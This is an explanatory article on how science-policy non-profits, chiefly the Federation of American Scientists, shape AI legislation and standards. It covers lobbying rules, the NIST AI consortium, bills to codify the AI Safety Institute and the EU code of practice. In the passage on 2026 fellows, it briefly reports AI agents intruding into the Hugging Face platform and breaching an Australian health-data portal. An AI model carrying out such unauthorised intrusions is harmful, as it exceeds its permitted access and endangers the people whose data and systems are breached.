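# Science-policy organisations and the drafting of AI legislation

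## What are science-policy organisations, and where do they enter lawmaking?

A science-policy organisation is a non-profit body that brings scientific or technical expertise to government decisions. Its staff write reports and policy memos, sometimes draft legal text, answer questions from legislators' offices, and sit on government advisory groups. In artificial intelligence (AI), these organisations work on questions such as how a government should test the most capable models, who should do the testing, and what a developer must report when something goes wrong. They cannot pass laws, so their influence depends on whether officials use their work.

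The Federation of American Scientists (2026), or FAS, describes itself as one of the oldest science-policy organisations in the United States. Scientists and engineers founded it as the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945, three months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some of them had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. They changed the name in early 1946 to attract a wider range of supporters, according to FAS's *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*.

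Their first legislative fight was over who would control atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill would have given the military most of that control. The scientists set up in Washington, wrote to members of both chambers and worked with congressmen on a rival bill, the McMahon Act, which became law in 1946 and created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. In *Our History*, FAS credits itself with an instrumental part in that Act and in the creation of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. The founders did not achieve their larger aim, international control of atomic weapons, and some members concluded that the public had not understood them.

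FAS had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, but in 1969 it was still running on about $7,000 a year and mostly volunteer labour. Professional analysts took over from famous scientists in the 1980s. Since 2018 FAS has described its method as "policy entrepreneurship", which means helping experts turn ideas into something officials can use. Its chief executive, Correa, writes in the *2025 annual report* that the name is recent but the way of working is decades old.

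FAS uses the same method in its AI work. In 2024, it announced that it had joined a group advising the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, on AI measurement (*FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium*). That year it also put out an open call for proposals that Congress could enact (*Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation*). By October 2026, it was running a fellowship for people writing policy on the most advanced models (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, October 2026).

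### Neighbouring kinds of organisation

Several other kinds of organisation do similar-looking work, and they differ mainly in whom they answer to. A trade association represents its member companies, as the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) does for technology firms. A campaign group exists to win particular political outcomes and often mobilises the public to get them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which the former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend launched in March 2024, ran petitions in 2025 against a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws.

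A company policy team speaks for one firm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its own Advanced AI Framework. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a non-profit that promotes outside assessment of AI systems, welcomed the framework's statement that "self-assessment is not enough". A government institute is part of the state. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside NIST, develops guidelines for evaluating AI and works with developers to test models before release, but it has no power to regulate them.

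The categories overlap, since ARI publishes research and FAS takes positions on legislation. In July 2024, FAS, ARI and ITI presented a letter from 50 groups to the Senate Commerce Committee (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The signatories wanted Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in statute. They argued largely on business grounds, saying that companies of all sizes would keep a voice in AI standards and that hesitant firms would adopt the technology sooner. Congress did not pass such a law that year. The next administration restructured the institute into CAISI and shifted federal attention from AI safety towards AI security, as Liu (2026) recounts in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. A statute would have made these changes harder to make by executive decision alone.

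### Why legislators need outside help

A member of Congress votes on farming, defence, health and taxation as well as AI, and relies on a small staff of mostly generalists. Congress once had its own body for technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 under a board with equal numbers from each party and each chamber. OTA produced about 750 studies, which usually set out the likely consequences of different policy options without recommending one.

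After the 1994 elections, a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to save money in Congress's own budget, and the office closed in September 1995. Critics had complained that its studies took too long and repeated work available elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service still answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, set up a technology assessment team in 2019. Neither fully replaces a specialist office, and outside groups supply much of what is missing. One such group, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), hired Henry Kelly, a former OTA scientist, as its president in 2000.

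OTA worked mainly on questions from congressional committees, and both parties oversaw it. A non-profit, by contrast, chooses its own questions, depends on its funders, and generally wants a particular outcome. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes a typical event in December 2025, when Fathom gathered committee staff, federal agencies and private-sector leaders to discuss independent evaluation of AI. The staff may well have learned a great deal, but Fathom promotes independent evaluation as a policy and so had an interest in what they concluded.

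### The path of a US bill

Outsiders can act at nearly every stage of a federal bill, though what they can usefully do changes along the way.

1. **Idea.** Someone notices a gap in the law. Anyone can do this, and no official has to agree first.
2. **Memo.** An expert sets out the problem and a remedy in a few pages, and takes it to the staff of a member or a committee.
3. **Discussion draft.** Lawyers employed by each chamber turn a member's idea into statutory language. Sometimes an outside group supplies a model bill, meaning a complete text for members to adopt or adapt. The sponsors may then publish a discussion draft for comment. Fathom praised this choice in the case of one AI bill because it let the whole field test the wording in the open. Changes are cheap at this point, since nobody has yet voted for the text.
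4. **Introduction.** Only a member can introduce a bill, which then goes to a committee. Outsiders can endorse it and help to find co-sponsors.
5. **Committee markup.** The committee may first hold hearings, with outside witnesses. At the markup its members debate amendments and vote on the bill. Experts can offer wording for an amendment, but a member has to propose it. Most bills never get this far.
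6. **Floor votes.** The House and the Senate must pass identical text, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Vote-counting and public pressure matter more here than technical skill, which favours campaign groups and trade associations.
7. **Signature.** The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Outsiders can do little beyond public appeals and private persuasion.
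8. **Agency rules.** Many statutes leave the detail to an agency, which publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. Technical expertise counts heavily again, because officials are now settling definitions, thresholds and test methods.

A bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress lapses, and its supporters must start again. The July 2024 letter reached the Senate committee just before the committee considered a Future of AI Innovation Act. That bill lapsed, and the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* was at the introduction stage in February 2026. Few AI bills pass. FAS observed in early 2024 that Congress had passed none of the many AI frameworks before it. In April 2025, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, posted without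 the subject's consent.

### How much a charity may lobby

Most US science-policy organisations, including the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may be "no substantial part" of its activities. Congress imposed the lobbying limit in 1934, apparently because members disliked giving tax deductions to people who paid for lobbying, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024).

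By default, the tax authority, the IRS, has no numerical threshold for "substantial" lobbying. It weighs the time and money a charity spends on lobbying, along with other circumstances. Chung notes that courts have accepted shares of between 5 and 20 percent of spending. A charity that wants certainty can instead choose a formula, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out. It allows 20 percent of the first $500,000 of the charity's spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year may put $400,000 into lobbying. It pays a 25 percent tax on any excess, and it can lose its status if it overspends heavily over four years. Appeals to the public have a separate limit, a quarter as large. Fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had chosen the formula by 2012,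 and the rest have some reason to be cautious because the default rule is vaguer.

The eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* defines lobbying for charities that use the formula. A charity lobbies directly when it communicates with a legislator or an aide, refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. "Specific legislation" includes a proposal that no member has introduced yet, so a charity that hands a Senate aide a memo urging a particular new AI statute may be lobbying before any bill exists.

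There are wide exceptions:

- A charity may discuss a broad problem with legislators without limit, provided it does not argue for or against a specific proposal.
- It may publish research that ends by favouring a bill, if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves and does not tell them to contact their legislators.
- It may give technical advice when a committee asks for it in writing. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* adds that the request must come from the committee as a body, so an informal question from one member's office does not qualify.
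- It may send an agency detailed draft rules, because agencies are not legislative bodies.

An organisation that wants to lobby freely can instead take section 501(c)(4) status, which is for "social welfare" groups. The IRS confirms that such a group may make lobbying its sole activity, but its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. Many organisations run both a charity and a 501(c)(4) group. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress may decline to subsidise lobbying through the tax system, and noted that the group in the case could lobby through a 501(c)(4) body and keep its other work in a separate charity.

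The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and public advocacy on AI risk, follows this pattern. Its sister body, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4) organisation whose priorities include US chip manufacturing and the security of computing hardware. It makes sense to set up the second body early, because a charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying cannot then convert to a 501(c)(4). However, 501(c)(4) organisations generally do not have to name their donors publicly. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objects in particular when they pass money to super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit on elections and must normally disclose their funders.

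### Practical proposals and abstract risk arguments

Under these rules, a charity can warn legislators about AI without limit, but it must limit what it spends on supporting a particular bill. A similar distinction applies in AI policy generally, between practical proposals and abstract risk arguments. A practical proposal specifies who must act, what they must do, under what authority, and with what penalty or budget. An abstract risk argument is a claim that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or extinction, with no legal measure specified.

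A FAS memo of October 2026 is a clear example of a practical proposal, specific enough for an official to accept or refuse each part. It concerns Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. Under the order, agencies write a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of early access. FAS objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes that the Department of Defense assign the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, under existing contracts, while the NSA director keeps the final decision. FAS puts the cost at roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, but concedes that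 a firm figure would need a formal estimate.

The best-known abstract argument about AI risk is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI professors and company leaders signed it. People who disagreed about policy could all sign partly because the statement mentions no government agency, duty or cost.

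Plenty of work falls between these two ends of the scale. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, has also recommended that the most advanced systems undergo independent audits before release, with auditors who could block a system they judged too risky. This is far more definite than a warning, but it doesn't specify whether the auditors would work for the government or only be accredited by it. One organisation can also work at both ends, as the Center for AI Safety does with its action fund. Even a drastic proposal, such as a bill to shut down dangerous AI systems, is practical if it specifies who may order the shutdown and on what grounds.

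### The policy window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon examined why an idea can sit unused for years and then pass in months, drawing on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three streams that run largely independently. In the first, people come to see conditions as problems, often because of a disaster or a new statistic. In the second, specialists develop and revise solutions, sometimes long before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and the balance in a legislature. A "policy window" opens when the streams come together, and Kingdon calls the people who join a waiting solution to a pressing problem "policy entrepreneurs". FAS describes its own method in the same terms.

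The events of 1945 and 1946 fit the pattern well. The bomb had made atomic energy an urgent problem, Congress had to put somebody in charge of it, and the scientists had a bill to support. FAS saw something comparable in 2026. When it announced its fellows that October, it listed a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability, a mass intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and another OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health-data portal. FAS wrote that scenarios policy people had debated for years now looked "considerably less hypothetical".

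Windows are easier to recognise afterwards than at the time, which limits the theory as a guide to action. It does suggest why a warning and a draft bill need not compete. A warning can help turn a condition into a problem that politicians feel obliged to address, while a draft gives them something to pass. Timing matters particularly for the draft, because a group that starts writing only after the incident may finish too late, once attention has moved on or an election has changed the majority.

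## What do these organisations do when government gives them a seat?

Governments take some outside advice through formal groups with a membership list and written terms. In the United States, the main group of this kind for AI is the NIST AI Consortium, which NIST, the standards agency, called the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) until May 2026. Its members include companies, universities, a few government bodies and non-profits such as FAS.

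### How an organisation joins

NIST invited applications to join its AI safety consortium on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order that gave the agency a long list of AI tasks. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the agency said it wanted help building a new "measurement science" for AI, meaning reliable ways to find out what a system can do and how it fails.

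1. **Letter of interest.** The applicant describes the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and any data, models or products it would use.
2. **Selection.** NIST accepts complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It also screens applicants under its own internal procedures, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* of July 2026.
3. **Agreement.** The organisation signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and premises, but the law does not allow it to pay its partner.

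NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* records that organisations had 75 days to apply to join the consortium and sent in more than 600 letters. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members, by NIST's count. The Federation of American Scientists, one of the first members, said it would help shape frameworks for AI safety. NIST later admitted more organisations that had applied in time, bringing the total to more than 280.

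The agreement commits each member to contribute something. A software company might provide a model or a dataset, and a university might provide laboratory space or a workshop venue. A science-policy organisation mostly has expertise to offer, and the 2023 notice listed 17 fields that would count, from red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to economic analysis. NIST cannot pay for any of this, so a non-profit has to cover its staff's time from its own grants. The agreement must also name everyone who takes part, including anyone who helps only informally or briefly.

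In 2026, NIST required existing members of the consortium to sign an amended agreement that limits their public statements about it to a fixed paragraph, which describes the collaboration and adds that NIST endorses no products. "Any further public statements should not be made," NIST tells members in the FAQs, though they may repost NIST's own announcements. A member planning an opinion article or other outside piece should send the draft to NIST, whose press office reviews and clears it. NIST doesn't define which articles this covers, but presumably it means those that discuss the consortium. Even on that narrow reading, the restriction matters more to a policy organisation than to most members, because commenting on government is its main work.

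### What the members have produced

The consortium's members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. By then the consortium had been working for ten months in five areas: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists three developments that members presented there. The first was a voluntary template, based on NIST's existing guidance for generative AI, that organisations could use to report how they manage risk. The second was research on how to test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, including how to assess its capabilities and model the threat. The third was an assessment of the difficulties of preventing deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

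NIST did not say which members had shaped which result. The organisations' own comments are no more informative, because they mostly date from the launch. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, says it is excited to support the consortium's work on evaluation, and the Center for AI Safety says it looks forward to working with NIST. There is no public evidence that FAS or any other non-profit member changed an output, though they may have done so. SecureBio, for instance, a member that works on biological threats, plainly had relevant knowledge for the chemical and biological research. No one can check the members' influence from the published record, and the 2026 limit on public statements makes them less likely to describe it themselves.

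Membership also carries little formal power. NIST cannot regulate, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in 2024, so a developer can ignore the reporting template without penalty. The consortium does not write legislation, its members do not vote on it, and NIST does not promise to use what they submit. Members do get early contact with the officials who write federal guidance on AI, and a chance to comment before a text is final. This can be valuable if a later law or contract refers to that guidance.

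### The change of direction in 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST gave the consortium its present name and invited new members. It said that some earlier work would continue but that the group would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology. NIST was following President Trump's AI Action Plan and his 2025 executive order on AI. FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, called the change part of a "trend away from safety".

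The lists of expertise that NIST asks for support this description. The 2023 list included AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming and socio-technical methods, which study how a system affects the people around it. None of these appeared on the NIST application page in October 2026. NIST had added security vulnerabilities and kept governance, explainability, psychometrics and economic analysis. In March 2026, NIST (2026) also listed among its tasks removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide on which much of the consortium's first work was based.

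The work itself has changed less than the vocabulary. Six task groups now carry it out:

- The **Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft** group is preparing a draft standard for checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.
- The **Annotation for AI Risks and Validity** group is developing tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in an existing NIST programme.
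- The **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** group identifies gaps in the science of evaluation and decides which are most urgent.
- The **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations** group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Its purpose is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.
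- The **AI Documentation Cards** group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The **Chemical and Biological Security** group, which NIST has restarted from the earlier consortium, shares methods for measuring AI risks in those fields.

At least three of these groups work on what the old consortium would have called safety. Experts on biological misuse and misleading output still have a place, although NIST now presents misleading output as an obstacle to intelligence work. A specialist in fairness would have more trouble seeing where to contribute. In July, NIST expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, so it is too early to judge the groups by their results.

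### From zero draft to standard

A zero draft is a preliminary version of a technical standard. NIST writes it with outside contributors and makes it as complete as it can before handing it to a standards body. The US government leaves most standard-setting to private bodies, so NIST can start a standard on testing AI but does not issue the final version.

NIST and the contributors first agree on what the standard should cover and write a full text. NIST then submits the text to a private standards organisation. One such organisation, the engineers' institute IEEE, is itself a consortium member. A committee at the receiving organisation, usually with many members from companies that would apply the standard, may rewrite the draft or reject parts of it. The committee generally needs broad agreement before the organisation can publish. The published standard is voluntary, but it gains force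 if a government buyer requires it, a regulator accepts it as evidence of compliance, or a court treats it as a measure of reasonable care.

Working on the zero draft may be the least resource-intensive way for a small non-profit to have a say. Standards committees can meet for years, and a company can pay an engineer to attend throughout, whereas a policy organisation may have one person covering the whole subject. A complete first text also tends to set the structure and definitions that later readers debate. But a non-profit that leaves after improving the zero draft will have nobody there to object if the committee removes its changes.

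### Do companies dominate?

Companies were a small majority of the original members. NIST (2024) published a launch list with 225 entries covering 224 organisations, as Humane Intelligence has two entries. NIST did not sort the organisations by type, and some are hard to classify, so any count is approximate. About 117 are companies and 10 are trade associations, together 57 percent of the total. About 38 are universities or parts of universities, and three are government bodies. The other 56 or so are mostly non-profits, including FAS, civil-rights groups and hospitals.

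These companies have different interests. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the list, but so are banks, accountancy firms, a tractor manufacturer and a seed company, which buy or use AI and might well want its sellers to test it more strictly. Several of the non-profits, including METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, exist because of worries about the most dangerous systems. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* noted that the Future of Life Institute was absent, though it may not have applied.

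In practice, the first-come, first-served rule favours organisations that hear of the invitation early and can quickly get their lawyers to approve a contract. Large companies have staff for both. The rule does not explicitly favour companies, and the letter requires little information. NIST estimates that its current form takes about five minutes. NIST did not reserve places for non-profits or aim for a particular balance. It admitted fewer than half of the applicants, but the member list omits those it turned away, so it does not show whether non-profits fared worse.

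Counting seats also leaves out the separate agreements that NIST makes with single companies. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models and was on the 2024 list, signed one in February 2025. The agreement's first product was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Even when the models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they answered it in most cases. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and a Scale executive said that officials must make the policy decisions. Still, Scale can say that it wrote a government test, and no non-profit in the consortium can publicly claim anything comparable.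 If companies have an advantage at NIST, it probably comes more from what they can afford to build than from how many seats they hold.

### The campaign to put the institute into law

Several members of the consortium that supported the US AI Safety Institute joined the 2024 campaign to give the institute a statutory basis. The July letter from 50 groups went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the leaders of the House Science Committee. FAS added its own argument that the institute mattered most to businesses outside the technology industry, which could not design their own tests and which NIST reached mainly through the consortium.

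The Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in July. The House committee passed the shorter AI Advancement and Reliability Act by voice vote in September, two days after Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it. A spokesperson for the House committee's Republicans told FedScoop, in *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*, that the House bill would authorise only a centre and a consortium of interested organisations, because NIST could already do the other things the Senate wanted.

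Tsalidis and Klein (2024), in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, went through the two bills clause by clause for the Future of Life Institute. Some of the differences they found were:

| | House bill (H.R. 9497) | Senate bill (S. 4178) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| Deadline for creating it | None | 90 days after enactment |
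| Who leads it | The under secretary of commerce for standards, or a designee | Not specified |
| Help for federal agencies with AI risk | Yes | No provision |
| Detecting and labelling AI-generated content | No provision | Tools and voluntary guidelines |
| Work with other countries | Allies and partners, not further defined | Alliances that exclude China until it meets its trade commitments |
| Reports to Congress | Budget and goals of the whole centre | Progress on a programme of test facilities |

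Tsalidis and Klein, whose organisation is best known for its warnings, did the same close textual work as FAS. They preferred the Senate bill's deadline and more detailed list of things to test, but the House bill's reporting duties and support for agencies. They criticised both bills for relying on companies' voluntary cooperation, and for wording that would let the new body develop testing standards without clearly requiring it to test models itself.

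The sharpest argument in the House committee was over the $10 million that the bill authorised. Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, said that Britain and Canada were spending millions more on their institutes, and proposed removing the figure so that Congress could provide more. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, replied that NIST had spent only $5 million on all its AI work that year and that removing the figure would give it "a blank check". Stevens withdrew her amendment. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, supported the bill but disliked the new name, which she thought would confuse people at home and abroad.

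The companies most affected supported authorising the AI Safety Institute. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists 11 endorsers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Scale AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for AI Policy. Eight of the 11 were on the consortium's original member list. Later that year, more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities asked Congress to authorise the institute before its term ended. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called authorisation an "easy, bipartisan step" in the group's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*.

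Congress did not adopt the proposal, and both bills lapsed in January 2025. Few AI proposals had looked more likely to pass, because the main developers, their trade association and several safety groups all supported it, and it imposed no new duties that anyone might oppose. Broad support got it through two committees in three months but did not secure the floor votes or settle the differences between the chambers.

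### What became of the institute

The institute became CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Department also made it industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy. In the response from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Carson welcomed the focus on security vulnerabilities and evaluation and asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority. He did not protest at the loss of the old name, and the House bill he had endorsed would also have dropped the word "safety".

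In 2026, Obernolte tried again with a bill that would put the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Two years earlier, his party's chairman had defended $10 million as more than enough, but by 2026 the centre's supporters were arguing about how much more it needed.

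Meanwhile, the executive branch kept changing the centre without Congress. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By late October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It remains industry's "primary point of contact" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

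The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement left after a few months. Its $10 million budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. Caroline Siegel Singh, a programme manager at FAS, argued in the article for leaving such policy to non-partisan experts. Others thought that a closer link to the White House might bring the centre more money and attention.

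The same investigation found that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre still publishes some other work, including a draft on evaluating "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its user, which NIST has opened for public comment until February 2027. An organisation outside the consortium can therefore still comment on the centre's methods, though it may not learn what the centre finds when it applies them.

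Even a statute could not have guaranteed the centre a capable director, and the 2024 House bill would have put the commerce under secretary, or someone that official chose, in charge of it. The bill's yearly reports to Congress might have helped most, because legislators would have learned what the centre was doing without having to ask.

### The European code of practice

The European Union gave outside experts a larger role and attached legal consequences to what they wrote. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act also provides for a code of practice to explain how developers can meet those duties. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting but appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the text. The computer scientist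 Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on catastrophic risk, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies govern risk internally.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024, including model developers, businesses that build on the models, copyright holders, researchers and civil-society groups. The chairs published a first draft in November, a second in December and a third in March 2025. Participants discussed each draft in four working groups and sent written comments, which the chairs used to prepare the next. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months after the date set in the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

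Because the chairs published successive drafts, outsiders could see what had changed, which is impossible with NIST's template. The clearest case is large-scale discrimination, which the early drafts included among the risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider, and civil-society groups objected strongly. The final code requires these developers to assess four specified risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other serious risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which to pursue.

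The pressure came from several sources, and the chairs' independence did not give everyone equal access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, reported in April 2025 that model developers could meet the chairs in dedicated workshops, while civil-society groups had far less direct access. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission that spring to object to the code. This does not prove that lobbying caused any particular edit. The chairs had to stay within the Act's definition of a systemic risk, and some may have thought that discrimination fitted it poorly.

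Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties it covers whether or not they sign. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that refuses must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them. A developer that breaches them can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

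## How does an expert's idea become a bill?

An outside expert who wants Congress to act on AI can propose a single measure that might pass by itself, or draft a complete law and look for members to sponsor it. In spring 2024, two Washington organisations each tried one of these methods, within weeks of each other. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) collected short legislative proposals from experts in many fields. The Center for AI Policy, a small 501(c)(4) group that lobbied Congress on catastrophic risk, published a complete bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to apply for permits.

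### One measure at a time

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) invited teachers, lawyers, labour organisers and company founders, as well as AI researchers, to apply for its AI Legislation Policy Sprint by 29 March 2024. It wanted "bipartisan and pragmatic" ideas. Authors had to propose legislation for Congress, whereas earlier FAS memos had been for federal agencies. Each author would spend three or four hours a week turning a summary into a proposal of 1,000 to 3,000 words, with help from a mentor and an editor, and would receive $1,500 if FAS accepted it. FAS hoped to have the authors pitch their ideas to congressional staff afterwards, but warned that it could not guarantee anyone would take them up.

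The sprint produced 15 memos, which the Federation of American Scientists' *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) groups by theme. Six are about education, including AI training for teachers and a national centre for AI in schools. Four are about research and innovation, including a visa for founders of security-related AI companies and legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Two are about healthcare. Three are about trust and safety and propose an early warning system for AI-powered threats, an incident reporting system, and the protection of children's voice recordings. The memo on voice recordings was released on 28 June (Dutta, *Policy memo published for the FAS AI Legislation Policy Sprint*, 2024).

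A member of Congress could adopt the proposal in any one of these 15 memos without taking a view on the others. Someone who cares about rural schools can sponsor teacher training without deciding whether AI might cause a catastrophe. If that bill fails, the others can still pass. The drawback is that the 15 measures do not add up to a system for overseeing AI developers, and most of the memos were not meant to contribute to one.

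### A memo and a similar bill

In late September 2024, less than three months after FAS published its memo on incident reporting, the House Science Committee approved the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. According to Axios, the bill would have required NIST to update the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, and to work with the Department of Homeland Security to support voluntary reporting of AI security and safety incidents. Representative Jay Obernolte, a co-sponsor, promised to fight for time on the House floor, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

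The memo may not have led to the bill, even though it came first and covers the same subject. The Axios report does not mention FAS. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis had introduced a bill with similar provisions on 1 May, eight weeks before the memo came out, so the idea was already circulating in Congress. Congressional staff could also easily have reached it independently, because aviation and cybersecurity have had incident reporting for years. The memo may still have saved an aide some reading, or reassured a member that experts approved. Distinctive wording in both texts, or a statement from the sponsor's office, would be better evidence of influence, but there is no public sign of either.

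### Endorsing bills that members have already written

FAS also lent its name to existing bills. On 11 September 2024, the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) had endorsed three of them:

- The Expanding AI Voices Act (H.R. 9403) would write into law, and widen, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that builds AI research capacity at historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and other minority-serving institutions.
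- The Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (H.R. 9197) would have NIST produce case studies, benchmarks and other guidance for small firms that use AI.
- The NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 9402, though FAS's announcement misnumbers it) would let the NSF award AI scholarships in fields such as agriculture and manufacturing, and pay for fellowships for teachers and school counsellors.

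Each bill had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, and none placed a duty on an AI developer. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised the nine bills for supporting AI "without burdensome or unnecessary regulations". FAS said it had chosen its three bills on their merits and did not claim to have drafted them.

In November 2024, twelve organisations asked the leaders of both chambers to pass the AI bills that had cleared committee before the session ended. The letter appears in the Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (2024), so the group with the most ambitious bill in Washington was by then also campaigning for some of the most modest ones. FAS's three bills lapsed with that Congress in January 2025, as did the bills to put the AI Safety Institute into law. Uncontroversial bills may also have few people pushing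 for them.

### The 2026 fellows

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has since turned this kind of work into a fellowship. More than 3,700 people applied to its Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship in 2026. Its AI safety fellows work on cybersecurity, biosecurity, national security and AI governance. FAS published their names along with a memo on Executive Order 14409. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres test AI models' hacking ability before the National Security Agency (NSA) rules on the models. It shows how many questions even a small proposal has to settle.

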